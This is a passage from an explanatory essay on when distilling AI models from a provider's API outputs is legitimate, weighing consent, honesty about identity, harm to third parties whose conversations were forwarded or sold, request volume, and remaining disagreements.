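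When a customer uses a paid API to build a product that does not compete with the provider, the provider gets paid and gains no new rival. For example, a shop that trains a small model on the API's outputs to sort customer complaints does not threaten the provider's research funding. If the provider's terms forbid even this, the shop should ask permission, but it is hard to see what harm the ban prevents.

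**Building a rival model against the provider's terms** breaks a promise that the developer made in return for something valuable. In the developer's defence, the provider imposed the same terms on everyone and may have broken other people's terms itself. Lambert adds that providers had mostly not enforced such bans, so developers could reasonably have thought that small-scale distillation was tolerated. These reasons are stronger for a university group than for a company that wants the provider's customers, because the company could learn from open models or negotiate.

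Whether **training on published outputs** is legitimate depends on how the outputs became available. People who post their ChatGPT conversations for others to read can expect others to learn from them. SenseTime's alleged purchases were different. Anthropic says resellers often save customers' exchanges without their knowledge, and some sell them to AI companies. The buyer may have broken no contract with Anthropic, but it cannot easily justify the purchase to people who thought their conversations were private.

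Anyone who **uses false identities after a ban** cannot claim to have misunderstood the provider's wishes. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. This deception makes the copying less legitimate, even though the answers are as useful for training as those an honest customer receives.

**Forwarding customers' requests** without their knowledge would be wrong even if the forwarding company paid in full under its own name. Services that offer many models forward requests all the time, but their customers know it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. The sessions that Xiaomi allegedly replayed to Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people.

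### What changes the verdict

Consent matters most in ordinary commercial cases, where the same training run is disputed only if the provider of the teacher model hasn't permitted it. But a provider's refusal carries less weight if it cannot give a reason that the affected people could accept. They could accept a refusal meant to recover research costs, but not one meant to keep everyone out of a market.

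Whether a developer was honest about its identity settles more cases than whether the provider consented, because almost nobody defends deception. A developer that disagrees with a provider's terms can argue against them publicly, and the provider can then decide whether to keep selling to it. A developer that uses an account under a false identity denies the provider that choice and makes the dispute harder for outsiders to judge.

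Harm to third parties can make a practice illegitimate even if the two companies agree to it. A contract between Anthropic and Moonshot would not have made it acceptable to secretly forward private conversations. The same is true of a safety risk, but only if the distilled model adds to the danger from models already available.

The number of requests affects how serious a wrong is more than whether something is wrong. A bank may buy 100 million answers to serve its customers without wronging anyone. If a practice is already doubtful, more requests can do more damage to the provider's business, and they make an innocent explanation less likely. But the number of requests is only a crude measure of harm.

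### Where reasonable people still differ

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns an honest customer who pays for a model's answers and uses them to build a competing model, in breach of the provider's terms. People who stress the customer's promise and the cost of research will side with the provider, while those who stress market concentration and the providers' own history will side with the customer. Evidence could change some of their minds. Defenders of distillation would have to accept some limits if it clearly reduced investment in frontier models, and providers would find the ban harder to justify if research spending held up.

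Other disagreements depend less on evidence. Someone who thinks the United States should control who gets the most capable models will see a geographic ban as a reasonable precaution, while someone in an excluded country may see it as a foreign company deciding what they may learn. People also disagree about how far responsibility passes down a chain of models. Refusing to use any model with a suspect ancestor could rule out a large share of open models, but ignoring ancestry would let a company benefit from fraud as long as someone else committed it. A workable middle position is to expect more of those who know more. A company with detailed evidence about a teacher model's origin would then have a stronger duty to act than someone who downloads the model for a course project.
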